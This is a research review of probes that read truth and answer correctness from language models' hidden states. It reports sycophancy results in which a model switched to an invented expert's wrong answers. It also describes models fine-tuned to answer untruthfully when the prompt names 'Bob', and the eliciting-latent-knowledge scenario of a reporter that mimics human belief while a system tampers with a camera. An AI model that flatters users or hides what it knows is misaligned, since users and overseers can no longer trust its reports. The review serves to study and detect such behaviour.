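A few experiments have trained a probe on text the model didn't write and tested it on text the model did write, as Azaria and Mitchell did with OPT-6.7b. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with Llama 3.1 8B in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on simple statements and their negations about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols. They then had the model answer each TriviaQA question 20 times and applied the probes to its answers.

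Of all the sampled answers, 55.3% were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were right, so it accepted about 93% of the right answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. Some of the improvement may come from recognising difficult questions, since the answers come from many different questions. Still, a probe trained only on statements was useful for the model's own answers.

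Bao and colleagues also tested the statement probes on MMLU, with one right and one wrong option per question. The probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU, which suggests that simple statements can be better training data than the exam. But the options came from the exam, so they weren't the model's own answers. For the trivia answers, the study reports no comparable result from a probe trained on those answers, so it isn't clear how much of the correctness signal the statement probe missed.

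The best evidence against a single feature comes from Ying and colleagues' test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. They asked Llama 3.3 70B multiple-choice science and math questions without context, then repeated each question with an introduction from an invented expert who favoured one option. The model switched to the expert's answer in 8.5% of cases. They paired each switch with a version of the question in which the expert favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it.

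In one version of this test, Ying and colleagues used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. Every switched answer was therefore wrong and every kept answer was right, so the labels matched objective correctness. Probes trained on statements were still barely above chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Probes trained on the sycophancy data were nearly perfect on that data, but such a probe had an AUROC of only 0.60 when tested on definitions.

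For these answers, the results are close to what we would expect if the features were separate, but the errors are unusual. The model's answer agrees with the expert in both versions, so a probe trained on this data may detect a conflict between the expert's claim and what the model worked out, which simple statements don't contain.

Training a model to be an assistant seems to weaken the overlap. With slightly different probe settings, statement probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers from the 70-billion-parameter model before this training, and 0.62 on those from the chat version. The difference was similar in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In two Qwen models, it appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights.

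Armstrong and colleagues got no benefit from their science direction on answers the model wrote itself. For each TriviaQA question, they generated five answers and chose the one that scored highest along the direction. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's single answer without random sampling. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the result to format, because the direction came from short answers and the model wrote longer replies. Bao and colleagues' prompts contained 5 or 20 worked examples, which probably kept the model's answers short.

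### The missing comparison

None of these experiments uses the same questions for the statements and the answers, and none covers worked solutions or programs. The statements and answers also differ in their context and their errors. Authorship by itself can't matter, because hidden states depend only on the text, but a model's answer often comes after its own working, which a statement lacks. Researchers usually make a false statement by inserting a wrong city or number, which the model may easily recognise as wrong, whereas the model's own wrong answers are ones it found likely. A statement probe could therefore fail on the model's answers because the errors are harder to detect, even if truth and correctness are the same feature.

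An experiment could vary these factors separately. The model would answer each question many times, and the researchers would keep the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each wrong answer would appear in two forms, at the end of the model's working and as a bare statement after the question. A random wrong number would appear in the same two forms. For the problem about Adam's class, where the right answer is 145 and the model answered 70, the false examples would be as follows.

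| Source of the error | With working | As a bare statement |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own mistake | The solution that ends in 70 | "The class is 70 points short of 400." |
| A random number | The right solution, with 83 in place of 145 at the end | "The class is 83 points short of 400." |

The researchers would pair each false example with a true one in the same form, train a probe on each of the four cells, and test each probe on all four, using new questions. They would compare examples only within the same question, to control for difficulty. A text baseline trained on the same cell would show how much the transfer depends on wording.

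If there is only one feature, a probe trained on any of the four cells should do about as well on each other cell as a probe trained on that cell. If probes failed only between the rows, the kind of error would be responsible, and the earlier failures with the model's own answers would be weak evidence for separate features. If they failed only between the columns, the working would matter. The researchers could then remove the statement directions from the hidden states, train a new probe on the worked solutions and measure how much accuracy remains.

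Two further checks would make the comparison of directions reliable. Training each probe twice, on separate halves of its data, would show how much of the difference between two directions is noise. Leaving a whole subject, such as logic, out of the training data would show whether any shared part extends to subjects the probes weren't trained on.

A program isn't true or false, but it could be paired with a claim about its behaviour, for instance that the function returns True for 15. The researchers could run the program to check the claim, and then test whether a probe trained on such claims also predicts which programs pass their tests.

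## Does a probe read correctness, or the model's own opinion of its answer?

When a model is wrong about whether its answer is correct, the simplest correctness probes mostly match the model's opinion. The main evidence is one study of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The study covers only cases in which the model judged its answers confidently. It also tests only mean-difference directions, so probes trained in other ways might track correctness better.

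### Why ordinary data cannot separate the two

Models endorse right answers more often than wrong ones, so a probe that detects only endorsement can still predict correctness well. Suppose a model endorses 90 of 100 right answers and 20 of 100 wrong ones, and a probe gives every endorsed answer a 1 and every rejected answer a 0. A randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8) and ties with it 26% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85, even though the probe contains no information about correctness beyond the model's opinion.

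Real models can judge their own answers more leniently. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, researchers at Google DeepMind asked Gemma 3 27B whether its own answers to about 7,200 trivia questions were correct. It judged 98% of the right answers correct, but also 68% of the wrong ones, so its yes or no alone would predict correctness with an AUROC of about 0.65. Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers had supplied, especially ones unrelated to the question. Truth probes are usually trained on supplied false statements, where the model's opinion probably matches the truth even more closely.

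### Four kinds of answer

Only conflict cases can show which of the two a probe detects. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, by Yi-Long Lu, sorts a model's answers into four cells, according to whether each answer is right and whether the model endorses it. The average hidden states of the four cells, μA to μD, give three directions:

mixed = μA − μD,

self-judgement = ½[(μA − μB) + (μC − μD)],

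correctness = ½[(μA − μC) + (μB − μD)].

Cell A contains right answers the model endorses, B right answers it rejects, C wrong answers it endorses and D wrong answers it rejects. The mixed direction compares A with D, the two cells where correctness and self-judgement agree. The self-judgement direction compares endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed, and the correctness direction compares right with wrong answers while holding self-judgement fixed. The mixed direction is the sum of the other two.

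Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, the first for correctness and the second for self-judgement, and self-judgement has twice as large an effect. The table gives each cell's average state and its score along each direction.

| Cell | Average state | Mixed (2, 4) | Self-judgement (0, 4) | Correctness (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, endorsed | (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| B: right, rejected | (1, −2) | −6 | −8 | 2 |
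| C: wrong, endorsed | (−1, 2) | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| D: wrong, rejected | (−1, −2) | −10 | −8 | −2 |

All three directions score cell A above cell D, so a test on those two cells can't distinguish the directions. On the conflict cases, the mixed direction scores endorsed wrong answers +6 and rejected right answers −6, whereas a correctness probe should score the right answers higher.

A researcher who labels answers only as right or wrong can get the same result without asking for the model's opinion. If the model endorses a share r of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones, the average right state minus the average wrong state is (2, 4(r − w)). Along this direction, an endorsed wrong answer scores higher than a rejected right one whenever r − w is above 0.25. With the 90% and 20% from the earlier example, the direction is (2, 2.8), so an endorsed wrong answer scores 3.6 and a rejected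 right one scores −3.6.

### The test on math and film questions

Lu tested Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on 5,549 math problems with numeric answers, most of them school word problems, and 17,856 questions about which actor played a character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. For each question with at least one right and one wrong answer, Lu drew one of each and asked the model after each, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept a pair only if the model gave "Yes" a probability of at least 70% or at most 30% for each answer.

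The hidden states come from the last token of the answer, before the question about correctness appears, so the probe's input can't include the model's reply to that question. Lu computed the directions on one subject, applied them unchanged to the conflict cases of the other, and averaged the AUROCs over the layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth. The last column of the table is for a direction computed from correctness labels alone.

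| Model | Computed on | Tested on | Self-judgement direction | Correctness direction | Correctness labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Math | Films | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Films | Math | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Math | Films | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Films | Math | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Math | Films | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
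| Qwen2.5 14B | Films | Math | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Math | Films | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Films | Math | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The self-judgement column shows how well the self-judgement direction separates answers the model endorsed from those it rejected. The other two columns show how well a direction separates right answers from wrong ones. In conflict cases, the model endorses only wrong answers and rejects only right ones, so an AUROC of 0.30 for correctness is equivalent to 0.70 for self-judgement. The self-judgement direction transferred in all eight tests. The correctness direction scored below 0.5 in all eight, although the confidence interval includes 0.5 for OLMo 3 7B when transferring from films to math.

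The last two columns are nearly the same in seven of the eight tests. The correctness direction, unlike the direction from correctness labels alone, gives endorsed and rejected answers equal weight. The reversed ranking therefore can't come mainly from the model endorsing right answers more often, as it did in the two-number example. OLMo 3 7B endorsed its right math answers only 10 points more often than its wrong ones (71% vs. 61%), yet the direction from those answers produced the most strongly reversed ranking.

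The pattern also appeared on the MMLU exam and TruthfulQA, for which Lu inserted each answer option as if the model had chosen it. The self-judgement direction was above 0.5 and the correctness direction below it in all 16 combinations of model, training subject and exam. The gap between the two directions remained when Lu replaced "Yes" and "No" with "X" and "Y" in the question about these options, in both possible assignments, so a general preference for the word "Yes" doesn't explain it.

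### The exception within math

The correctness direction usually failed even when Lu trained and tested on different questions from the same subject. The self-judgement direction had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.92 in these tests. The correctness direction was above chance only for Llama 3.1 8B on math, where it had an AUROC of 0.69 and the self-judgement direction had 0.65. In the other seven cases, the correctness direction had AUROCs of 0.22 to 0.48, and the two highest of these are not clearly different from chance.

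The Llama result shows that a mean-difference direction can rank right answers above wrong ones even when the model's judgement ranks them in the opposite order. But when Lu applied Llama's math direction to film questions, its AUROC was 0.22, so whatever it detected in math did not carry over.

### Why the correctness direction scores below chance

A direction unrelated to correctness would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.22 needs another explanation. The two-number example doesn't explain it. In that example, correctness and self-judgement shift the hidden state at right angles to each other, so the correctness direction ranks the conflict cases perfectly.

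Write a for the shift that correctness causes and b for the shift that self-judgement causes, so that the average states are a + b, a − b, b − a and −a − b. The correctness direction is then 2a. Along it, endorsed wrong answers outscore rejected right ones by

2a · (2b − 2a) = 4(a·b − a·a).

The ranking reverses when a·b is larger than a·a. This can happen when the two shifts point in partly the same direction and self-judgement has the stronger effect. With a = (1, 1) and b = (0, 3), the averages for cells A to D are (1, 4), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −4), and the correctness direction is (2, 2). Along this direction, endorsed wrong answers score +2 and rejected right answers score −2. A probe that used only the first number of the hidden state would still make no mistakes in this example, because that number is 1 for every right answer and −1 for every wrong one.

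The two shifts might overlap partly because "endorsed" is a coarse label. A model may give its endorsed right answers a 99% probability of being correct and its endorsed wrong ones only 80%. Comparing right with wrong answers within the endorsed group would then also capture this difference in confidence, and the same can happen within the rejected group. The correctness direction would contain a good deal of self-judgement even though the formula was meant to remove it. Researchers could test this by comparing right and wrong answers to which the model gave the same probability of being correct.

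Lu's further analysis fits this explanation. Instead of looking only at conflict cases, it uses all four cells and fits

z = γ + β₁·o + β₂·s + β₃·o·s,

where z is an answer's score along a direction, γ a constant for each question, o is +1 for right and −1 for wrong answers, and s is +1 for endorsed and −1 for rejected ones. For the correctness direction, β₁ was between 0.10 and 0.23 and β₂ between 0.35 and 0.69. Both were positive in all eight tests, so the direction does tend to rank right answers above wrong ones when the model's judgement is the same. It ranks endorsed answers above rejected ones more strongly, and on conflict cases that stronger effect wins. The self-judgement direction also favoured right answers when the judgement was held fixed, as one would expect if it reflected a finer assessment than the model's yes or no.

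### How far the result reaches

Lu selected the answers in a way that produces many conflict cases. The models' verdicts matched the facts for only 55% to 75% of these answers, when guessing would match half. Qwen2.5 14B rejected 72% of its right answers to film questions. The procedure kept only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so it left out the firm misconceptions that are hardest for probes to detect. Conflict cases could be much rarer among ordinary answers.

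Keeping only confident judgements also favours self-judgement, because it selects the cases where self-judgement is strongest. The gap between the two directions' AUROCs was positive in 252 of 280 combinations of layer and test with this filter, and in 228 without it, so the filter accounts for only part of the gap. It also discards a lot of data. Only 362 of OLMo 3 7B's 1,584 usable pairs of math answers passed.

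The conflict cases mostly come from different questions, so question difficulty could affect the ranking. A model may endorse wrong answers mainly on familiar-looking questions and reject right ones on obscure questions, and a direction that detects familiarity would then produce the same ranking. In Qwen2.5 7B's math data, only 63 of the 2,307 pairs consist of a rejected right answer and an endorsed wrong one to the same question. The formula with a constant for each question removes this influence, and self-judgement still had a larger effect than correctness in every test. Its effect also remained larger after controlling for answer length and token probability.

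The most serious limit is that Lu used mean-difference directions and did not test trained probes such as logistic regression. A logistic regression can learn a direction less aligned with self-judgement if that helps separate right from wrong answers, as the first number does in the example with overlapping shifts. Villuri and colleagues' probe for logic problems suggests that trained probes could do better, because it was right in most of the cases where Qwen3-4B's verdict was wrong. But the model was judging conclusions it was given rather than its own answers, and its wrong verdicts may have been close calls, which Lu's filter would have removed.

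### The opinion is there before anyone asks

A correctness probe at the end of an answer can pick up the model's opinion only if that opinion has already formed. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* provides evidence that it has. The researchers showed Gemma its own answer, followed by a line break and then a request to judge it. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the line break, which can't depend on the later request. The probe predicted Gemma's later yes or no with an AUROC of 0.986. Among wrong answers, its AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best predictor that combined the model's stated confidence with its token confidence.

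The 0.986 shows that the model's later verdict on its answer is almost fully predictable from the hidden state at the end of the answer. Because the probe's labels were these verdicts, the result doesn't show what the DeepMind researchers conclude, that the hidden state contains more information about the model's accuracy than its stated confidence does.

The verdict also appears to depend on information stored at the line break. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages almost completely removed Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the line break's original hidden state in layer 30 recovered about 74% of that ability. Erasing the line break's state alone had no effect, apparently because the answer's last token carries the same information.

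Another result suggests that these hidden states contain more than the model's opinion of its answer. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers when asked to try again, and about a third of the new answers were right. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which ones were right, but a probe at the line break did, with an AUROC of 0.61 (0.77 for Qwen2.5 7B). This evidence is modest, and it concerns whether the model can find the right answer on a second attempt, not whether its first answer was right.

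### Uncertainty and error in individual features

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, separated correctness from uncertainty, which is related to self-judgement but doesn't require asking the model anything. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the four options' probabilities,

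H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option. To break up the hidden states, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands.

One study compared each feature's activity on confident right answers with its activity on confident wrong answers and on uncertain right answers. In Llama, 255 features were more active only on the confident wrong answers, 700 only on the uncertain right answers, and 102 on both. A classifier using the 255 features predicted correctness barely better than chance. Three of the 102 features, all from one layer, had an AUROC of 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 for entropy. The useful signal about correctness was therefore in features that also track uncertainty.

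Patel and colleagues then switched off 55 mixed features in Llama. The entropy fell by 75%, which means the model became far more confident, but accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 63.0%. Confidence can therefore change almost independently of correctness.

However, the division into feature types is fragile. When the researchers split the questions at the median entropy instead of comparing only the extremes, just 7.5% of Llama's error-only features stayed error-only, and most of the others moved to the mixed category. The researchers also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some may have been labeled error-only by chance, which would help explain why error-only features predict so little.

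Studies of stated confidence leave a similar ambiguity. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes on Qwen2.5 7B's hidden states can predict both the model's accuracy and its stated confidence, and that the two probe directions have a cosine below 0.04. A low plain cosine is weak evidence that the two are separate. The relation also depended on the prompt, since the cosine between the two directions changed from +0.26 to −0.63 when the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in a single prompt.

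*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that in GPT-2, a small, older model, sparse features linked to wrong answers respond to hedging and words of uncertainty, while those linked to right answers respond to names, numbers and specific facts. Each feature explained less than 6% of the variation in correctness, so these labels describe only a small part of what a probe uses.

### A direction for agreement in general

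If probes do detect the model's opinion, that would help explain why one direction works on both math and films, since a model can endorse an answer on any subject. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) looked for such a direction in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5 14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and took the first principal component of its hidden states. They then gave the model simple claims about the order of letters in the alphabet. The claims' scores along this component correlated at 0.995 with their scores along a direction computed from the same claims.

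The correlation alone doesn't show that the component represents truth. The model's verdicts on such claims probably match the facts nearly every time, and the hidden states are taken just before it gives its verdict. In smaller models such as Qwen2.5 3B, the component matched the models' own responses better than the facts. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret it as mainly reflecting the model's internal confidence.

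Lu and colleagues also changed the hidden states along the component in eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. This shifted the models' answers and the accompanying reasoning. In one example, the model's output supported the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet with the false reason that "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues expect the component to have little influence when a model simply calculates, as in 3 + 8, because there is no claim to endorse. They have not tested this, or whether the component similarly affects longer mathematical reasoning.

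## How could correctness probes help elicit the truth from a model?

Correctness probes could help people find out what a model represents as true, but they are more promising as a source of tests and labels than as general detectors of truth. They could be useful when a model has information that its users lack. For example, a user who asks whether a large program has a security flaw may be unable to check the answer. That answer could be false even if the model's hidden states contain the right one, perhaps because training rewarded answers that people found convincing.

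### Two reporters that agree on every easy question

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imagined security system that guards a diamond to illustrate the problem. A model receives camera footage and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look good. To predict that footage accurately, the model must represent the tampering somewhere, but the footage doesn't reveal it.

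One possible remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the model's internal computation. People supply the answers for simple situations that they fully understand, and hope that the reporter will also answer honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would have the same training loss, because both are right about every simple situation. The direct translator converts the model's own picture of the situation into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage would believe. Their answers differ only where a person would be fooled. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces those mistakes.

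This is a thought experiment, and Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training would usually produce the human simulator. They want a method for which nobody can construct a counterexample, so a single plausible failure counts against a method, however rarely it would happen. A correctness probe is a very simple reporter with the same ambiguity, because its labels come from checkable problems and several features could fit those labels.

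### Candidates from methods without labels

Burns and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of unreliable labels by not using any. Their probe relies on a logical property of truth, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If p⁺ is the probability it gives to the "Yes" copy of a question and p⁻ the probability it gives to the "No" copy, its training minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

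Both terms are zero when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

One experiment suggested that such a probe can be right when the model's output is wrong. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each test question. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy was 82.1% without the wrong answers and 83.8% with them. But the other models mostly ignored the wrong answers, and adding correctly answered questions instead had a similar effect. The prefix may have lowered accuracy only because it was unusual text, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that output falsehoods for a reason.

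The bigger difficulty is that many features have the logical property, as *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves. Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a river, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a first term of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0 and a second term of min(h, 1 − h)² = 0. A river detector therefore reaches the lowest possible loss, as a truth detector would. The proof doesn't show that training will find the river detector. That depends on how prominent each feature is in the hidden states and whether a linear probe can represent it.

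The same study then tested what the label-free methods find in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers used the methods to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after randomly adding "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The methods classified the reviews at chance. Two of them, the leading principal component and a clustering method, predicted the added word with high accuracy. The probes trained with the loss of Burns and colleagues predicted it perfectly in many runs, and the runs differed only in their random starting weights.

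A more realistic version introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with her opinion chosen at random. The label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Alice's opinion is close to what a human simulator would report, because it is what a particular person believes. In real text, a label-free method might return what most people believe, what a character in the text believes, or what the model is about to say. Burns and colleagues suggest that statements joined by "and", which are true only if both parts are, could at least be used to identify, without labels, which end of a direction means "true".

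Label-free training has improved since then. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues present an algorithm that is competitive with training on human labels for recognizing common misconceptions, checking GSM8K solutions and judging how helpful a reply is. A chat assistant they trained with it from the base version of Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 outperformed a similar assistant trained with human supervision. But people can judge all of these tasks, so the results don't show which feature the algorithm would find for questions that people can't check.

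Correctness signals could help choose among the candidates in three ways. A correctness probe could itself be the candidate for truth. Problems whose answers a program can check could serve as a test that every candidate has to pass. Programs could also label answers to problems that people can't solve, where truth and human opinion differ.

### Correctness as the candidate

Using a correctness probe directly as a truth detector assumes that the feature separating right from wrong answers on problems we can check also represents truth on problems we can't, even when the model's output is false. The evidence so far is mixed. Probes for statements transfer only partly to a model's own answers, and vice versa. The statement probes of Ying and colleagues nearly failed on answers in which the model had given in to a user. The most direct test of the assumption is an older experiment with deliberately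 untruthful models.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer truthfully when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They wrote 12 datasets of two-choice questions, each with a correct set of labels and a plausible wrong one. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the model should answer "True" to "327 + 471 = 898" for Bob and "False" for Alice (the correct sum is 798). In another dataset, which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, producing 96 quirky models.

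They trained probes only on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset and tested them on Bob's questions from the hardest quarter. For addition, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number. On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either one, just as training can't distinguish the two reporters in the diamond example. The two can differ on Bob's questions, so testing there helps show which one the probe learned.

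Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered,

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is 0.53, the AUROC on hard questions of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's contexts. The ceiling is 0.87, from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. The best method, logistic regression on two hidden states per question (one for each possible answer), had an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, which recovers 75% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. It recovered 89% when the probe was transferred from Alice's contexts to Bob's without also going from easy to hard questions.

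These results depend on which layer the probe reads. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's questions usually kept tracking the correct answer in Bob's contexts, but in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where the probe's AUROC, on the kind of question it was trained on, was at least 95% as far above chance (0.5) as the best layer's. If the best layer scores 0.90, for example, they take the first layer that scores at least 0.88. This rule needs no labels from Bob's contexts, so someone could apply it to a model they distrust.

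Label-free probes did worse. When the researchers fitted them on Alice's easy questions alone, the method of Burns and colleagues and the leading principal component each recovered 54% of the gap. Fitting them on all the questions, including the hard ones and Bob's, reduced those figures to 15% and 36%. The extra data made the probes worse, even though the supposed advantage of label-free methods is that they can learn from hard questions nobody can label. However, the label-free probes rarely followed the model's output, so their scores on the training questions better indicated how they would do on Bob's.

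The quirky models are an easier case than a capable model that has learned to mislead. The fine-tuning taught each model both the right answers and the wrong ones, with a name to switch between them, and it changed the weights only slightly. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, the share of the gap that the best method recovered fell from 76% to 69% (excluding the largest model). The share recovered also varied widely between datasets, with 92% for the sentiment of reviews and 40% for science questions. In every dataset, the model judges a statement or a candidate answer, so none of the probes had to assess a long solution the model had written, which is the usual task of a correctness probe.

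Mallen and colleagues also pursued the more modest goal of flagging outputs that people shouldn't trust. They ran Alice's easy questions through the probes for all the layers, fitted a normal distribution to the probes' outputs, and measured how far the outputs for each new question fell from it. With the best probes, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95, without any examples of untruthful answers. The distance may partly reflect the name "Bob" rather than the falsehood. On the three datasets where the models answered Bob and Alice in much the same way, the AUROC was lower but still well above chance, at 0.78 to 0.85 for logistic regression.

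*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) later repeated the quirky-model experiments with recurrent networks, which process text with a memory of fixed size. *MechELK* (2026) includes quirky models in a benchmark for a method based on sparse autoencoders, tested on two Llama 3 models and Mistral 7B. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites quirky models as evidence that hidden states can contain right answers when the output is wrong, but replaces the probe with a second persona trained inside the model to report on it. If trained on checkable questions, that persona, like any other reporter, might learn to report what people would conclude. No published study appears to have repeated the test from easy to hard questions with mathematical solutions or programs that the quirky model writes itself.

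### Correctness as a test for other candidates

A test on checkable problems is less ambitious, because the correctness probe doesn't have to represent truth everywhere. A researcher collects candidate probes by any method and discards those that fail to rank right answers above wrong ones on problems a program can check. This test would quickly eliminate probes that track the random word or Alice's opinion.

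The test is fair only if the truth feature is present in the model on those problems. Burns and colleagues point out that this requires a model that can evaluate a claim and does so when it processes the text. If a small model does not know how to solve a competition problem, even a perfect reading of what it takes to be true would score near chance. The test should therefore use problems that the model often solves. Passing it is weak evidence unless the researchers compare answers to the same question, because a feature that tracks how easy a question is could otherwise pass too.

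The model's own judgement of its answer is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because it usually agrees with correctness. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, the directions followed the model's judgement when the two disagreed. Whether that disqualifies a feature depends on what people want to elicit. Suppose the model misreads the problem about Adam's class, concludes that the answer is 70, and judges that answer correct. A feature that scores 70 as correct is wrong about the problem but accurate about what the model takes to be true. It would help someone who wants to know whether the model is misleading them, but not someone who wants the right answer.

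Conflict cases alone can't show whether a probe has found a feature for the model's belief or one for its future output. That requires cases in which the model outputs something other than what it would otherwise have endorsed, as the quirky models do when the prompt mentions Bob. A good test would include both kinds, with separate results for each, because only the second kind shows whether a probe gives information that people couldn't get by asking the model.

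### How many labels are needed?

Suppose that two candidates have passed the test so far and give the same verdict on 95% of problems. If researchers label problems at random, the chance that at least one of n labels falls on a disagreement is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If 5% of problems distinguish the candidates, it takes 59 labels on randomly chosen problems to have at least a 95% chance of seeing one that does, since 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ about 0.049. The labels for the other problems don't help to choose between the candidates.

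Researchers do not need labels, however, to find where the two candidates disagree. They can apply both to 1,000 unlabelled problems, find the 50 or so on which the candidates disagree, and label only some of those. Each problem has two possible verdicts, so if one candidate matches the labels on 90% of the disagreements, the other matches on 10%. Suppose that each candidate is initially equally likely to be the better one, and that the first three labels all favour candidate A. This result has a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729 if A is better and 0.1³ = 0.001 if B is, so the odds are 729 to 1 that A is better. If researchers labelled problems at random, they would need about 60 labels on average to find three disagreements.

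If k labels favour A and m favour B, the general formula for the odds is

(q / (1 − q))^(k − m),

where q is the share of disagreements on which the better candidate matches the labels. Four labels for A and one for B also give 729 to 1. A less accurate candidate needs more labels, because with q = 0.7 three labels in a row give odds of only about 13 to 1. The calculation assumes that the labels are independent, so five variations of one problem shouldn't count as five labels.

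The odds also compare only A with B, so the labels will favor one of them even if neither is the truth feature. Labels on disagreements can't reveal a mistake that both candidates make, so finding one requires labels on problems where they agree. If the candidates share an error on 1% of problems, researchers need to label 299 random problems for a 95% chance of seeing such an error. It would make sense to use a few labels on disagreements to choose between the candidates, and many more on random problems to check the chosen one.

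### Labels for problems that people can't solve

If two candidates agree on every problem that researchers can label, the 0.95 in the formula for random labels becomes 1, and the chance of seeing a disagreement is 1 − 1ⁿ = 0 for any n. The direct translator and the human simulator are such a pair. Even a million labels for questions that people answer correctly wouldn't separate a feature for truth from a feature for what people believe, because the two disagree only on questions that people get wrong.

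Mathematics and programming can help distinguish a feature for truth from one for human belief, because a program can check some answers that people can't work out for themselves. For example, the claim that 1,000,036,000,099 is prime is false, because the number equals 1,000,003 × 1,000,033. Most people with pencil and paper would give up long before finding such large factors, but a computer finds them at once, and anyone can confirm them by multiplying. A candidate that represents what an unaided person would believe wouldn't reliably classify the claim as false, but a feature for truth would if the model had worked out the factors. Formal proofs and programs with thorough tests could provide similar labels for much harder problems.

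Correctness labels for hard questions are valuable because they are difficult to get. Mallen and colleagues wanted to test probes on questions that are hard for experts, but found this impractical because nobody would have had the true answers to compare with. They used the hardest quarter of ordinary datasets instead. Problems that a program can check avoid this difficulty.

This approach relies on the program being right. If it checks only some inputs, as HumanEval's tests do, a feature for "will pass these tests" fits the labels better than a feature for "is correct", just as human mistakes favour the human simulator. The model must also be able to solve problems that people can't, or its hidden states won't contain the information that the labels are supposed to identify. Finally, the feature must behave the same way on the questions that people care about as on the program-checked problems.

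There is almost no direct evidence on these assumptions. Published studies of correctness probes use school and competition mathematics, logic puzzles and short programs, all of which some people can solve, and mostly models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The nearest result comes from the quirky models' arithmetic. After training on easy questions, the best probe recovered 88% of the gap for multiplication and 81% for addition on Bob's hard questions. This shows that a probe can generalize to larger numbers within one kind of task, but not what happens when a model solves problems by methods that no person has thought of.

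### From checkable problems to the rest

A feature that passes every test in mathematics may not represent truth in medicine, politics or advice. A claim that a program can check is usually precise and has a single right answer, but whether "this contract protects you" is true depends on circumstances, and people may disagree about what would make it true. The probes of Poulis and colleagues lost much of their accuracy when arithmetic statements took more steps, so a large change of subject could reduce accuracy even more.

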